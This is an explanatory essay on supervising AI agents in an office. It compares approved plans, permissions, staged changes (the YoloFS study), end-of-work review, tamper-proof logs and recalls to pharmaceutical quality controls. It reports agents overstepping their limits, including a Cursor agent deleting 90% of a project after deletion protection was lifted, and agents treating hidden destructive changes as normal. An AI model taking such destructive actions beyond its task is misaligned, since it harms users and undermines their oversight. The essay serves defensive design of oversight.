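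A person who approves an agent's plan has not checked whether the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. A plan also can't cover everything the agent might find, such as two customers with the same number in a database.

Medicines factories investigate any departure from the master production record as a deviation. An office could likewise have software compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and pause the agent when it does something the plan doesn't mention. This would catch an unplanned deletion but not a wrong address in a planned email.

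Permissions set limits on the agent without describing the task. The office might let it read customer records and write to the new database, but not delete anything or send email. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. If Codex's automatic reviewer refuses a request, OpenAI has the agent look for a safer approach or ask the user.

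Nobody checks actions that an agent's permissions already allow. When Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents, the default settings of Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent change any file in the project, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot asked first. Of the cases they studied, 42% involved harm outside the project, so a perfect boundary around the project would not have prevented the other 58%.

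A permission may also outlast the task that justified it. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The office should make such permissions expire when the task ends. It should also expect people to grant broader permissions as they tire of being interrupted. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users within OpenAI had approved whole categories of commands that could do almost anything.

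### Signing before the work takes effect

The closest equivalent to quarantine is staging, in which the agent works normally but its changes don't take effect until a person accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that does this. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the files as if the change had been made, so it can continue with the next step, but it can't accept the change itself. At the end, the user sees a list of every file the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes.

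YoloFS also saves the state of the files after each command and shows the agent what changed. The researchers tested this with 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a tool for tidying code that also deleted documents. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, but a user could still have recovered the original files.

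A real user might not have done so. In one of the three tasks, a command copied the program to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took the deletion for an ordinary part of the job. Someone skimming a list of changes at the end of the day could easily agree. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code, whereas a real list of changes might cover hundreds of files.

Staging reduced interruptions as well. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed nearly all the tasks either way. A program simulated the user, so the test measured the number of interruptions but not how well people would handle them.

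Staging works only for effects that can wait. YoloFS can hold a deleted file, but it can't undo the agent reading a password, so it prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. It doesn't cover email or payments. The office could stage those in other ways, by having the agent save emails as drafts and prepare payments without sending them. Later steps may then stall, because a customer can't reply to a draft. If the supervisor rejects an early change, the agent may also have to redo everything it built on that change.

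The last option is to approve only the finished work. Anthropic reports that agents at Adobe build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, then give engineers a finished code change to review. At Nuro, agents run research overnight and have code changes ready for review by morning. The agents don't have to wait for approval while they work, and the reviewer can judge the result as a whole.

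The code stays in a kind of quarantine until someone merges it, but the commands the agent ran while writing it have already taken effect. A reviewer can't tell from a correct web page that the agent deleted an unrelated folder while making it. This kind of sign-off is therefore safest when permissions or staging have already limited what the agent could damage. It also leaves all the reading until the end, when people may skip it, as they did with about a third of the code changes at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

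### Recalling what an agent did

An office that lets an agent act before anyone reviews the work needs some equivalent of a drug recall. When a company reports a defect, MHRA asks how many batches it affects, when the company first and last distributed them, how much stock remains, whether they went to other countries and whether there have been similar complaints.

The office should be able to answer similar questions about the wrong addresses. It needs a log of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter, showing the model version, the instructions, the files changed and the people contacted. The log should also record who approved the plan or permissions. Someone must be able to stop the agent and any unsent emails immediately, without first working out why it failed.

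The office can reverse many of an agent's changes if it has recent backups that the agent can't delete. It should test the backups by restoring a deleted folder, preferably on a weekend when the person who knows how to do it is away. If an agent sends 400 wrong emails, the office should compare the emails sent with the corrections that reached customers, much as a medicines company compares the packs it delivered with those it recovered in a recall.

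An agent's action is harder to recall once it reaches another organisation. If the agent sends a supplier the wrong order, the supplier's agent may accept it, reserve the stock and book a lorry before anyone notices. Reid and colleagues point out that no single organisation's controls can reach every failure of this kind. The office can ask the supplier to cancel, but it can't recall the lorry itself.

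For such actions, approval in advance is worth the delay, and there may be few enough of them for a person to read each one properly. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets Claude Code run without individual approvals for all of his own coding. When it reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to individual approvals and reads each comment before it goes out.
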